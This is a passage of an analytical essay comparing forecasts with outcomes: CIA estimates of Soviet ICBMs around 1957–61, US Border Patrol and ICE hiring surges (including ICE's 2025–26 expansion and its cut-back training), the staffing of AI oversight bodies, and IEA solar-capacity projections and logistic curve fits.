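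The official figures came from National Intelligence Estimates. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) coordinated them, the State Department and the armed services contributed, and anyone who disagreed could say so in a footnote.

### How the numbers changed

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957) forecast that the first ten missiles would enter service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after them. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) lists the later revisions. In May 1958 the intelligence agencies moved the date for the first ten to some time in 1959, because the Soviet Union had fired fewer test missiles than expected. In November they raised the probable time needed to reach 500 from two years to three.

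The next estimates forecast what the Soviet Union would actually deploy. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) predicted 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) put the figure for that month at 50–100, and its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961) cut it to 10–25. Even that was probably too high, since historians usually count about four launchers at Plesetsk in northern Russia that year, besides the pads at the test range. Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* cites later CIA reports that the Soviet Union probably had three ICBMs during the American election campaign of 1960.

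The press printed much higher figures. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs to the United States' none in 1959, and 2,000 to 130 in 1963. Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, repeated these figures the following January in *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips 1959). The table compares them with official estimates, including those in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960).

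| Estimate | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsop, July 1958 (missiles) | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| August 1958 (missiles the Soviet Union could have) | 100 | 500 at the earliest | 500 at the latest | – |
| February 1960 (launchers) | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960, CIA director's view (launchers) | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| June 1961 (launchers) | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
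| September 1961 (launchers) | – | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |

The rows use different units. In 1957 the analysts imagined 50 sites with ten missiles and five launchers each, so their 500 missiles would have had 250 launchers. The official figures therefore fell less between 1958 and 1960 than they seem to.

Alsop's first two figures match the earliest dates in the estimate of December 1957. His later figures rise by 500 a year, close to that estimate's peak production rate of 40 a month, or 480 a year. This suggests, but does not prove, that somebody had extended an estimate of capacity. Phillips wrote that there was "every reason to believe" that the Russians would meet "this estimate of their capability".

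### From a ceiling to a forecast

In December 1957 the analysts had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to make ICBMs in quantity, so they asked what its economy could manage if the missile had a very high priority. They chose a goal of 500 missiles, which they called arbitrary, and worked out what it would take. Factories would raise output from 6–7 missiles a month to 40 over 10–14 months, and might have to make more than 700 in all because testing and training would use up many.

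With a steady climb over twelve months, the first year's output would be

$$\frac{6.5 + 40}{2} \times 12 = 279,$$

and the other 421 missiles would take ten and a half months at the full rate. Production would therefore fit inside two years. Each launch site would take 9–24 months to build, depending on how much blast it had to withstand. The whole system would cost the equivalent of $2.2–3.5 billion without warheads, and would need about 28,000 men in its launch and guidance crews. The analysts judged this "well within Soviet economic capabilities". Earlier that year, in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), they had identified electronic equipment as a bottleneck for Soviet missiles, but only until about 1958.

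These sums give a capacity ceiling, the most a country could produce if it tried. The agencies warned in an August 1958 footnote that the figures were not an estimate of "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". But they also wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force at the earliest practicable date, so readers could easily mistake the ceiling for a forecast.

To forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, American analysts had to judge how much of its capacity to build them Soviet leaders would use. In February 1960 they calculated that destroying most American bomber bases would take 400–500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, which would require a crash programme. They saw no sign of one, and doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for it when American bombers already in the air could still retaliate. They settled on an estimate of 140–200, which they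 thought fitted the unhurried pace of Soviet tests and a goal of deterrence and pre-emptive attack.

Rovere's *The Missile Gap* (1960) reported that Defence Secretary Thomas Gates had already told the public that new intelligence and "new" methods of calculation made the position look better. Critics accused the administration of replacing a hard measure with a guess about intentions. The new estimate was a guess, and about ten times too high, but it was closer to the truth than the old measure, which gave the most the Soviets could build. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* put the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 at "about 100", lower than the official figure.

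By August 1960 the agencies had conceded that they could not rely on calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union needed, because the results varied too much. They drew up three illustrative programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy thought the smallest was most likely, the CIA director thought the middle one was, and the Air Force thought the largest was. Officials from the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's office expected something between the two larger programmes.

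### Where the error entered

The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed 450,000–500,000 pounds and was about twice the size of the American Atlas. It could travel long distances only by rail. Crews could not keep it fuelled, so each missile needed nearby storage for at least five large rail tank cars of propellant. The Soviet Union took about two years to build each of the two big pads at its test range.

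By spring 1961 the American agencies agreed on most of these facts. They also knew that missile production was not limiting deployment, since one large factory could have supplied 125–200 missiles for operational use by mid-1961. The limit was how fast launch complexes could be built. The analysts allowed 18–24 months for each one and thought that 50–100 new launchers a year was consistent with what they had seen.

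American analysts had used the size of the first Soviet intercontinental missile to estimate how fast the Soviet Union could deploy launchers, but had given too little weight to whether Soviet leaders would want many launchers for a rocket that large. In September 1961 they concluded that the leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

The allowance for undetected sites made the error larger. In June the CIA estimated 10–15 complexes and 50–100 launchers, but it had reasonably good evidence of only two to four complexes. It added the rest to account for sites it had probably missed. At a typical four to six launchers each, two to four complexes would have had 8–24 launchers, almost the same as the September estimate. This close match is partly luck, because only one of the CIA's two best-supported sites, Plesetsk, was among the five confirmed or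 possible complexes in September.

Other evidence also supported a low figure. A footnote in June reported that senior Soviet missile officers had described the claim that the Soviet Union already had hundreds of ICBMs as "idle talk", though they expected it to have them eventually. Their comments came through secret channels that had been reliable before. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had good reason to encourage the claim, since he could frighten the West with missiles that did not exist at almost no cost.

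### What the photographs changed

American U-2 spy planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union in May 1960, after a missile shot one down. In August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, its first photographic reconnaissance satellite. By the time of the September 1961 estimate, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty. The declassified text of the estimate omits most details of its sources, but according to Gresham, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, also supplied some of the evidence.

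The new intelligence also confirmed that the Soviet Union was building missiles in large numbers, though most could reach only Europe. The agencies now estimated that it had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles. In February 1960 they had forecast 250 for mid-1961, which was almost exactly right, while they had overestimated ICBMs about tenfold. They had more evidence about the medium-range missiles, since the Soviet Union had fired about 100 of one type by the end of 1957. These missiles were also much easier to deploy, with support equipment that fitted on trucks.

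### The dispute between the services

In June 1961 the agencies could not agree even on how many launchers already existed.

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| CIA | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 200–400 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 | – |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 | 850 |

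The Army and Navy argued that launchers for such a huge rocket were major construction projects, which American intelligence would have noticed. An intensive search had not identified any probable sites. They added that the Soviet Union normally built a prototype launch site at a test range before or during construction in the field, and that work on a prototype site for the ICBM had first appeared in 1960.

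The Air Force started from the belief that Soviet leaders wanted clear military superiority and would not be satisfied with deterrence. It attributed the lack of confirmed sites to secrecy and poor coverage, and listed six areas with good evidence of sites and about 20 more under study. It wrote that if some proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", so by that reasoning ruling out a site would not lower the estimate.

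A failed search is stronger evidence that there are few complexes when searchers are more likely to find those that exist. Suppose searchers have a one-in-four chance of identifying any given complex, independently of the others. They will miss both of two complexes 56% of the time, but all of twelve only 3% of the time. Finding nothing then favours two complexes over twelve by about 18 to 1. If the chance is only one in twenty, the figures are 90% and 54%, and finding nothing is weak evidence for the smaller number. The Army and the Air Force in effect disagreed about this chance, though neither put a number on it.

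Each side also had an interest in how high the estimate was. The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, and a high estimate of Soviet forces strengthened its case for more. Its bomber command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built, while the plan in Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* was for 500. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which the Navy needed for its own missile submarines. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but it had to produce a text that the others would mostly accept, which may have drawn its estimates towards the middle. The Army and Navy gained from a low estimate, yet theirs was the most accurate for 1961, so these interests don't show who was right.

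The longer-term forecasts were more accurate. In a later estimate that the State Department has published, the agencies put the Soviet force for mid-1964 at 205–235 launchers. That is near the bottom of the CIA's range from June 1961, within the Army and Navy's range, and about a quarter of the Air Force's figure. The CIA's June 1961 estimate was far less accurate for that month than for three years ahead, because by 1964 the Soviet Union had a missile it could deploy in quantity.

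### Is it safer to guess high?

Defenders of high estimates argue that the two possible errors have unequal costs. If the United States expected too many missiles, it would waste money, but if it expected too few, it might lose its bombers in a surprise attack. Suppose that each missile too few in the plan costs $c_u$ and each one too many costs $c_o$. The planner should then prepare for the number $n^*$ at which

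$$P(\text{true number} \le n^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

If a shortfall does nine times as much harm as an excess of the same size, the planner should prepare for a number that the true figure has only a 10% chance of exceeding.

This rule is for deciding what to prepare for, and it gives no reason to raise the forecast itself. The State Department's intelligence director distinguished between the two by asking that policymakers see both the likely Soviet force and the largest possible one. He put the largest at 200 launchers and said that number was definitely less likely than 100. Nathan had asked Kuznets for a similar separation in 1942. Caution can justify a high upper limit, but even the bottom of the CIA's range in June 1961, 50 launchers, was several times the true figure.

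The consequences of a Soviet lead in missiles were also uncertain. An analyst argued in the CIA's *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* (1959) that even 200–500 missiles would not make a surprise attack safe for the Soviet Union. Between a quarter and a third of American bombers could be on 15-minute alert, and hundreds of Soviet missiles would have to land almost simultaneously. He thought Soviet planners would still expect at least 100 megatons in retaliation. That figure was a personal judgement, but it makes the worst case look much less likely than the public debate implied. He still accepted as fact that the Soviet Union would have many more ICBMs by 1961 or 1962.

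Overestimates can do more harm than wasting money. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the supposed missile gap helped set lasting patterns in the arms race. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault. If fear of a gap increased the American build-up, and Soviet leaders built more in response, the overestimate helped to create the threat that analysts had feared. Nobody knows how much of the Soviet build-up this explains, since Soviet leaders had other reasons, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962. American analysts later made the opposite mistake. In the 1960s they failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. Routinely lowering every estimate would have made that error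 worse.

Preparing for a high number makes most sense when the rival's building sites are hidden. Once an observer can see them, the time needed to build a launch complex gives 18–24 months' warning. Satellite pictures of data-centre sites now give warning in much the same way. In September 1961 the agencies thought the Soviet Union might add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but only if it started a major construction programme within a year, which they expected to detect.

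### What a rival could build and what it is building

That September, the CIA's acting director, Charles Cabell, sent the White House a memorandum for President Kennedy (Cabell (1961), in *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces*). He wrote that the Soviet leaders had "deliberately elected" to deploy only a small force, although they could have deployed considerably more. The agencies now estimated 10–25 launchers, about 2–6% of the 400–500 they had thought possible in a crash programme. But nobody ever tested that upper limit, and because the rocket was so hard to deploy, the true limit may have been much lower.

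A capacity ceiling can still rule out some claims. Alsop's figure of 1,000 missiles for 1961 was twice the most the agencies had thought the Soviet Union could have by then. To judge claims below the ceiling, a forecaster needs evidence of what the rival has ordered or begun, such as construction sites, troops in training, or tests of a model suited to mass deployment. The same applies to estimates of Chinese AI chip output, because the factories' output may also differ from their capacity.

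## Hiring surges in government agencies

When a legislature pays for 10,000 new officers, it creates announced capacity. The agency still has to attract applicants, check their backgrounds, train them and put them to work beside experienced colleagues, while some of its existing staff leave. US immigration agencies have attempted three such surges since 2006. The first largely succeeded, the second failed, and a forecast of the third based on the second would have been badly wrong.

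### The Border Patrol and the orders of 2017

The Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection in the Department of Homeland Security, guards the border between official crossings. In 2006 President George W. Bush asked for 6,000 more agents by the end of 2008. By its own staffing records, the Border Patrol had 12,349 agents in September 2006 and 20,119 three years later, a rise of 63%. Its academy shortened the course for recruits who already spoke Spanish, and the recession probably made a secure federal job more attractive.

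That surge also influenced later hiring rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 144 current or former CBP employees who were arrested or indicted for corruption between 2005 and 2012. This was well under 1% of the staff, and it does not show that the newest agents were the most corrupt. But Congress was worried enough that in 2010 it required CBP to give applicants for law-enforcement jobs a polygraph test. By 2017, about two-thirds of those who took it were failing.

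In January 2017 President Donald Trump ordered the hiring of 5,000 more Border Patrol agents and 10,000 more officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. In *Challenges facing DHS in its attempt to hire 15,000 border patrol agents*, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) estimated that the Border Patrol would need 750,000 applicants and ICE some 500,000, or 150 per agent and 50 per officer (The Washington Times, 2017). Neither agency had an operational plan for where to send the new staff, according to the American Immigration Council's *Government Watchdog Questions Need for More ICE and Border Patrol Personnel*.

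These ratios depend on how many people pass each stage. If $A$ people apply and a share $s_i$ of those who reach stage $i$ get through it, the number hired is

$$H = A \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n.$$

A test that two-thirds of applicants fail has a pass rate of $s = 1/3$. Dropping it would triple the number hired from the same pool, unless a later stage rejected the same people. ICE used the polygraph only when a check found a problem, so the test alone could account for the gap between 150 and 50, though the two jobs differ in other ways.

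The Border Patrol had 19,828 agents in September 2016 and 19,648 three years later. CBP had hired the consultancy Accenture to help it recruit 7,500 people, under a contract worth up to $297 million. The inspector general found that after ten months and $13.6 million, Accenture had processed two accepted job offers. CBP ended the contract in 2019. ICE did not get its 10,000 officers either. Hiring stayed slow after that, and GAO's *DHS Hiring* (2024) found that DHS missed its time-to-hire targets for nine of 13 priority positions in fiscal 2022.

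### What ICE changed in 2025

In July 2025 Congress funded another attempt to expand ICE, including $8 billion for hiring. The administration wanted 10,000 new deportation officers by January 2026. Past experience suggested it would fail. WBHM's *ICE recruits former federal workers to join its ranks amid hiring spree* reported that ICE had struggled to grow for a decade, under presidents of both parties, and that hiring bonuses had brought CBP few additional applicants. Experts it cited also warned that more enforcement staff could worsen an existing imbalance, because the rest of the deportation system would not grow with them.

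This time ICE changed almost every stage of hiring. It removed its age limits and offered signing bonuses of up to $50,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did the ICE Whistle-Blower Complaint Say About Hiring Practices?* reported the changes to vetting described by a former unit chief who had supervised it. The inspector general documented the cuts to training in December 2026, and MPR News' *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026) reported his figures.

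| Stage | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| First checks | Fingerprints, a long security form and database searches, usually 7–10 days | Decisions without the complete form, fingerprints or polygraph |
| Full background check | Could take months, sometimes overlapping with training | Many officers started work with it pending |
| Academy, for recruits new to policing | 543 hours over 72 days | 297 hours over 42 days |
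| Training, for former police | 29 days in person | Online and self-paced, usually under ten days |

ICE denied cutting any training. It told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that recruits now trained for 12 hours a day and so received "the same hours" as before, followed by an average of 28 days of training on the job. At 12 hours a day, 42 days would total 504 hours, close to the old total. But the inspector general counted 297 hours, about seven a day, and ICE did not challenge the findings in its reply to his report. A former ICE instructor told the Post that recruits need to make their mistakes in a controlled setting before they go into the field.

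Cutting the ICE academy's course from 72 days to 42 lets the same classrooms take about 70% more recruits a year. The gain in officers is smaller if more recruits fail. Ryan Schwank, a former ICE lawyer who taught at the academy, said that roughly half his students failed after the hiring rush, whereas failures had been uncommon before. At that failure rate, if those who failed stayed to the end of the course, the academy would have produced fewer officers than with the old course and a pass rate near 100%. ICE has cited the lower graduation rate as proof that it kept its standards, according to The Daily Beast. The lower rate could equally mean that weaker candidates were reaching the academy, and Schwank said that the tests had become easier.

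ICE expanded this quickly mainly by letting many recruits bypass the academy. DHS said more than 85% of the new hires had worked in law enforcement, which allowed them to train at home. According to The Atlantic's *The Truth About ICE's Recruiting Push*, about 1,200 recruits had finished the academy and 3,000 the online course by January 2026. ICE had also rehired about 800 retired officers.

CBP is a useful comparison because it was recruiting for the same president in the same year. It received 50,000 applications for law-enforcement jobs in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, up 40% on a year earlier, yet it struggled to hire people faster than it lost them (Government Executive, 2025). One likely reason for the difference from ICE is that Congress had required CBP's polygraph by law, whereas ICE's managers could shorten their own courses and, rightly or not, waive their own checks. The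 former unit chief believed that some of these shortcuts broke federal rules.

### How many people ICE added

On 3 January 2026 ICE announced that it had hired more than 12,000 officers and agents, raising their number from 10,000 to 22,000 "in just about four months". It had received more than 220,000 applications, or about 18 for each claimed hire. Many people had applied for three or four jobs, so the number of applicants per hire was lower.

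Five days later the federal government's personnel office published its own records. NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem’s Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* found that ICE had hired 7,114 people since Trump took office and lost 1,746. Those records stopped at the end of November (GBH, 2026), so December's recruits could in principle have made up the difference. Later records suggest that they did not. Uno TV's *ICE registra elevada cifra de dimisiones y despidos* (2026) reported about 12,000 hires between January 2025 and June 2026, including 4,400 in 2026, which leaves about 7,600 for 2025.

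ICE did not answer NOTUS's questions about the difference. It may have counted people who had accepted an offer but not started, since it had sent more than 18,000 tentative offers by December. DHS's count of 11,751 that month also included lawyers and support staff as well as officers, according to 99.5 The Word's *ICE Hiring Surge Under Trump Breaks Records*.

By July 2026 ICE had 29,000 employees, about 8,000 more than when Trump took office, according to *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* (Berzon and Aleaziz, 2026). The number of deportation officers, the job Congress had mainly funded, is harder to establish. In March the White House's border adviser, Tom Homan, claimed roughly 10,000 new ones, according to *Homan Vows Aggressive Deportations Beyond Violent Criminals* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The inspector general counted 2,253 recruits who graduated from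 the shortened academy course between August 2025 and July 2026. *ICE deployed recruits after a few hours of online training* (Mother Jones, 2026) put these recruits at about a quarter of the active workforce. If that workforce includes only deportation officers, there were about 9,000 of them, up from around 6,000 in 2025.

| What it counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and agents hired, as claimed | To January 2026 | 12,000 | ICE |
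| All employees hired | January–November 2025 | 7,114 | NOTUS |
| All employees hired, minus those who left | January–November 2025 | 5,368 | NOTUS |
| New deportation officers with a badge and gun | January 2026 | about 5,000 | The Atlantic |
| Full-time employees hired | January 2025–June 2026 | about 12,000 | Uno TV |
| Net growth in all employees | January 2025–July 2026 | about 8,000 | Berzon and Aleaziz |

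The government reached its figure of 12,000 hires about six months after announcing it, and only by counting every kind of employee and ignoring departures. The sceptics were further off, since anyone who expected a repeat of 2017 would have forecast almost no growth. The Border Patrol's earlier surge would have been a better reference class. The Border Patrol grew by about 18% a year from 2006 to 2009, and at that rate ICE's staff of about 21,000 would have gained 5,800 people in eighteen months. That is a little over a quarter below the actual gain, but closer than either a forecast based on 2017 or the official claim.

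The 2017 base rate of 50 applicants per officer failed because it depended on the standards then in force as well as the labour market, and managers could change those standards in a few weeks. A forecaster can prepare for such changes by listing the stages of a process and identifying who can shorten each one. An official can cut a course from 72 days to 42 by signing an order, but the inspector general saw no sign that anyone had analysed the purpose of the days removed.

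### Departures, checks and mistakes

ICE lost more than 2,900 people in the first half of 2026, two for every three it hired. An average of about 480 left each month, up from 170 a month during the first ten months of Trump's term. Resignations rose from about 15% of departures in 2024 to more than half, and dismissals rose from under 1% to 18%. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, the data analyst Abigail Haddad (2026) calculated from personnel records up to August that three in ten of ICE's new officers had already left.

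Some of them left because they failed checks that ICE had postponed. The agency had dismissed about 200 recruits during training by October 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and it had removed hundreds of new hires by the following spring. Vetting remained a bottleneck after the recruits had started work. Berzon and Aleaziz reported that nearly 7,500 people were still waiting for a full background check in September 2026. Outside contractors do much of the work, but federal employees have to review each file. They are trying to finish while the recruits are on probation and easier to dismiss.

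Evidence about the quality of the new officers is suggestive but patchy. The UnPopulist's *Many ICE Recruits Have Records of Misconduct and Criminality* reports that the Washington Post checked about 300 new hires whose names had leaked and found that at least 19 (about 6%) had past allegations of misconduct, criminal charges or other warning signs. Nobody has published the same check for officers hired before 2025, and the leaked names may not be typical, so we cannot tell from this figure how much worse the intake became. Nor can we tell from individual cases, such as a fatal shooting in Maine in July 2026 that reporters linked to a recent recruit. The evidence against the online course is stronger. Five recruits finished it in under two hours, one passed an exam on the 32nd attempt, and deportation officials themselves called the programme ineffective.

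Supervision probably suffered too, although the published figures do not measure it directly. In January 2026 ICE had about 4,200 newly trained officers and roughly 6,800 experienced ones, counting returning retirees. That is about six newcomers for every ten experienced officers, a ratio at which the Penrose effect would be expected to cause trouble. Previous police work would have made many of the newcomers easier to absorb, but would not have taught them immigration law.

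ICE has since reversed part of the change. DHS announced a return to the old in-person standards in June 2026, and ICE has accepted the inspector general's recommendation to retrain the officers who took the short courses. Those who went through the academy missed 34–45% of the earlier 543-hour course, or about 185–245 hours each. Across all 2,253 graduates, that is 200–270 years of full-time work. The short courses postponed much of the training, and ICE will now have to take officers off duty to complete it.

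ICE is also preparing another surge. Berzon and Aleaziz reported that it aims to hire 5,000 new employees by the end of 2026. *Trump administration to hire 5,000 more Immigration and Enforcement agents* (Figueroa Hernandez, 2026) described this goal as part of a plan to hire 10,000 through 2029. Hiring 5,000 people in the last three months of the year would take about 1,700 hires a month, more than twice the pace of the first half. ICE also says it will vet recruits more strictly this time. If people kept leaving at the earlier rate, the agency would grow by only about 3,500.

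### Arrests and deportations

ICE arrests rose 16% in two months, from 43,900 in June 2026 to 50,925 in August, according to DHS figures reported in La Nación's *Deportaciones masivas*. The workforce cannot have grown nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have other causes. Agents were under pressure to work seven days a week, and state and local police were cooperating more.

ICE had also borrowed staff before most of its recruits arrived. Defense One (2025) reported that about 20,000 employees of other agencies were helping with immigration enforcement, along with more than 12,000 from ICE's own investigations branch, when the deportation branch had around 6,000 officers. Many of the borrowed staff presumably helped only part of the time. Even so, a forecast of arrests based on the number of deportation officers would have left out most of the available labour. It would also have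 left out the reduction in the time investigators spent on crimes such as drug trafficking.

Deportations did not keep up with arrests. Between April and June 2026, the number of people ICE arrested and booked into detention each day rose by 32%, while removals stayed roughly flat and the detained population grew (Calderon and Cann, 2026, *Immigration arrests hit a new record, DHS says in long-awaited data*). The experts who had warned about an imbalance seem to have been right. DHS reported more than 491,000 arrests and 483,200 deportations for fiscal 2026 (Rahman and Gooding, 2026, *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts*). The deportation total was ICE's highest for any year, but it was less than half of the administration's goal of one million.

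### Government bodies that oversee AI

The agencies that test and regulate AI systems are far smaller by comparison, and they struggle to find the few people they need because companies want them too. In 2023 Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher in the field. The government reported more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, and the institute reported more than 100 in 2025.

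It did this partly by changing the rules on pay. Its job advertisements in 2024 and 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, only about £69,000 was ordinary civil-service salary, and the rest was a special allowance for technical skills. Even £145,000 is far below what leading AI companies pay.

The European Commission set a clearer target in May 2024, when it said that its new AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, would employ more than 140 people. In 2025 it put the number at more than 125. This total looks close to the target but overstates how many people the Commission recruited, because it formed the office partly from officials who already worked on AI. The total also includes lawyers, economists and administrators, while the British figure covers only technical staff. The office has hired many of its specialists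 as contract agents, who must normally be EU citizens. Their basic pay starts at around €4,000 a month on a scale that applies to every EU institution, so the office cannot raise it for engineers on its own authority, whereas ICE could shorten its own courses.

Britain's allowance was also an exception to the usual rules, but it kept the same entry requirements and gave more people who were qualified a reason to apply. A forecaster in 2023 who assumed ordinary civil-service pay would probably have expected the institute to stay much smaller.

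## Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for most of two decades, whereas people who doubted that ICE could expand were wrong for a year or so. The best-known solar forecasters worked at the International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris organisation that advises mainly rich countries on energy. Its annual reports include World Energy Outlook, which covers the coming decades, and Renewables, which covers the next five or six years. Both give solar capacity, the power that panels can deliver in strong sun, in gigawatts (GW). The world had 23 GW at the end of 2009 and about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025, the latter according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

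| IEA report | Projected additions, GW a year | Actual additions in those years, up to 2025, GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| World Energy Outlook 2009 | about 10 (2010–2030) | about 170 |
| World Energy Outlook 2017 | 74 (2017–2040) | about 280 |
| Renewables 2022 | about 250 (2022–2027) | about 450 |
| Renewables 2025 | nearly 600 (2025 only) | 605 |

The IEA's 2009 outlook projected that solar capacity would reach 244 GW in 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. The main scenario in its 2017 outlook projected that builders would add an average of 74 GW a year for more than twenty years, about the same as they had installed in 2016.

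The accurate figure in the last row is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported it in October, when three-quarters of the year had already passed. Measurements of the outcome also vary by organization. The IEA's total for 2025 was 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 511 GW (TaiyangNews' *IRENA*), and the trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW (pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026)). The totals differ partly because some counts use the rating of the panels and others use the smaller amount of power that reaches the grid.

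The IEA has long replied that its outlook contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario shows what would follow from a given set of policies, and it isn't wrong if governments then change those policies. This is a fair defence of any single outlook, but a weaker one for a series of outlooks that all turned out too low, because by the third or fourth a reader could see that unchanged policy was an unlikely assumption. It doesn't cover the Renewables reports, which the IEA presents as forecasts and bases on announced projects and market information. In 2022 the IEA expected almost 1,500 GW over six years, and builders installed that much in about three and a half. American analysts attached a similar warning to their missile figures in 1958, and readers treated those as forecasts too.

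### Why the projections stayed flat

Governments often renewed or replaced their solar subsidies, partly because panels had become cheaper. A modeller who counts only existing policies misses this, because they assume that each subsidy will expire on schedule and that no new ones will be added.

Modellers also started from costs that were too high. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared the American solar and wind costs that climate modellers had used for 2020 with the real costs, and almost all the modellers' figures were higher. Many of the scenarios dated from before 2020, so their 2020 costs were projections. When the researchers reset the scenarios to the true starting cost, only a quarter still had higher costs than the paper's own forecast.

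Errors in forecasting cost and quantity reinforce each other through the learning curve. Suppose the price of panels falls by 20% each time world capacity doubles, which is close to the historical rate. Capacity doubled almost seven times between 2009 and 2025, enough to cut the price to about a fifth. If the world had added only the 10 GW a year in the 2009 outlook, capacity would have doubled three times and the price would have halved. A modeller who forecasts too few panels will therefore forecast too high a price, which then makes the low forecast seem justified.

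Many modellers also cap how fast an industry can grow, because otherwise their software would build everything in the first year a technology became cheapest. Such a cap makes sense for reactors, but panel factories take much less time to build. Chinese companies have built too many, so the supply of panels is not the bottleneck now. The IEA estimates that over 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money and that more than 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024 (Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026)).

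Flat projections of annual solar additions may finally be right. The World Energy Outlook 2025 projected average additions of 540–650 GW a year to 2035, depending on the scenario (TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). According to pv magazine, additions stay near their 2024 level in the lower scenario, mainly because grids struggle to absorb so much solar power. In November 2026 the IEA forecast about 3,600 GW for 2026–2031, or 600 GW a year, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026).

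Infobae reported that new solar installations in China fell by 55% in the first nine months of 2026, after the government replaced fixed payments for solar power with competitive auctions. Developers had rushed to finish projects before the change, which inflated the total for 2025. A forecaster who raised all the IEA's figures because its past forecasts had been too low would have done badly in 2026.

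### Fitting an S-curve too early

Forecasters who distrust policy scenarios often extend the historical trend instead. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off as they fill their market. The usual equation is the logistic function,

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $P$ is capacity, $L$ the ceiling, $k$ the initial growth rate and $t_0$ the date of fastest growth, at which capacity rises by $kL/4$ a year.

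Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted this curve to world solar capacity up to 2015. They estimated a ceiling of 314–397 GW and put the fastest growth in 2013 or 2014. Adding the industry's forecasts to 2020 raised the ceiling to 665–851 GW. In 2025 alone, builders added more than 397 GW, the top of the first range.

There was reason to expect capacity to reach a limit. Annual growth had dropped from 75% in 2011 to 29% in 2015, and the same method gave estimates within 20% of the true ceilings when applied to nuclear and hydroelectric data from before 1985. But the paper's yearly figures show where the slowdown came from.

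| Solar capacity added, GW | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 22.1 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Rest of the world | 8.1 | 12.2 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 42.5 |
| Total | 30.2 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 51.0 |

European governments were cutting subsidies while solar installations in the rest of the world were growing rapidly, and neither trend was visible in the global total. The fitted curve implies that annual installations would peak at about 45 GW, but they had already exceeded that in 2015, the last year in the data. Even for Europe, where the curve fitted well, the estimated ceiling on total capacity was only 95 to 104 GW, and the European Union added almost 70 GW in 2025 alone.

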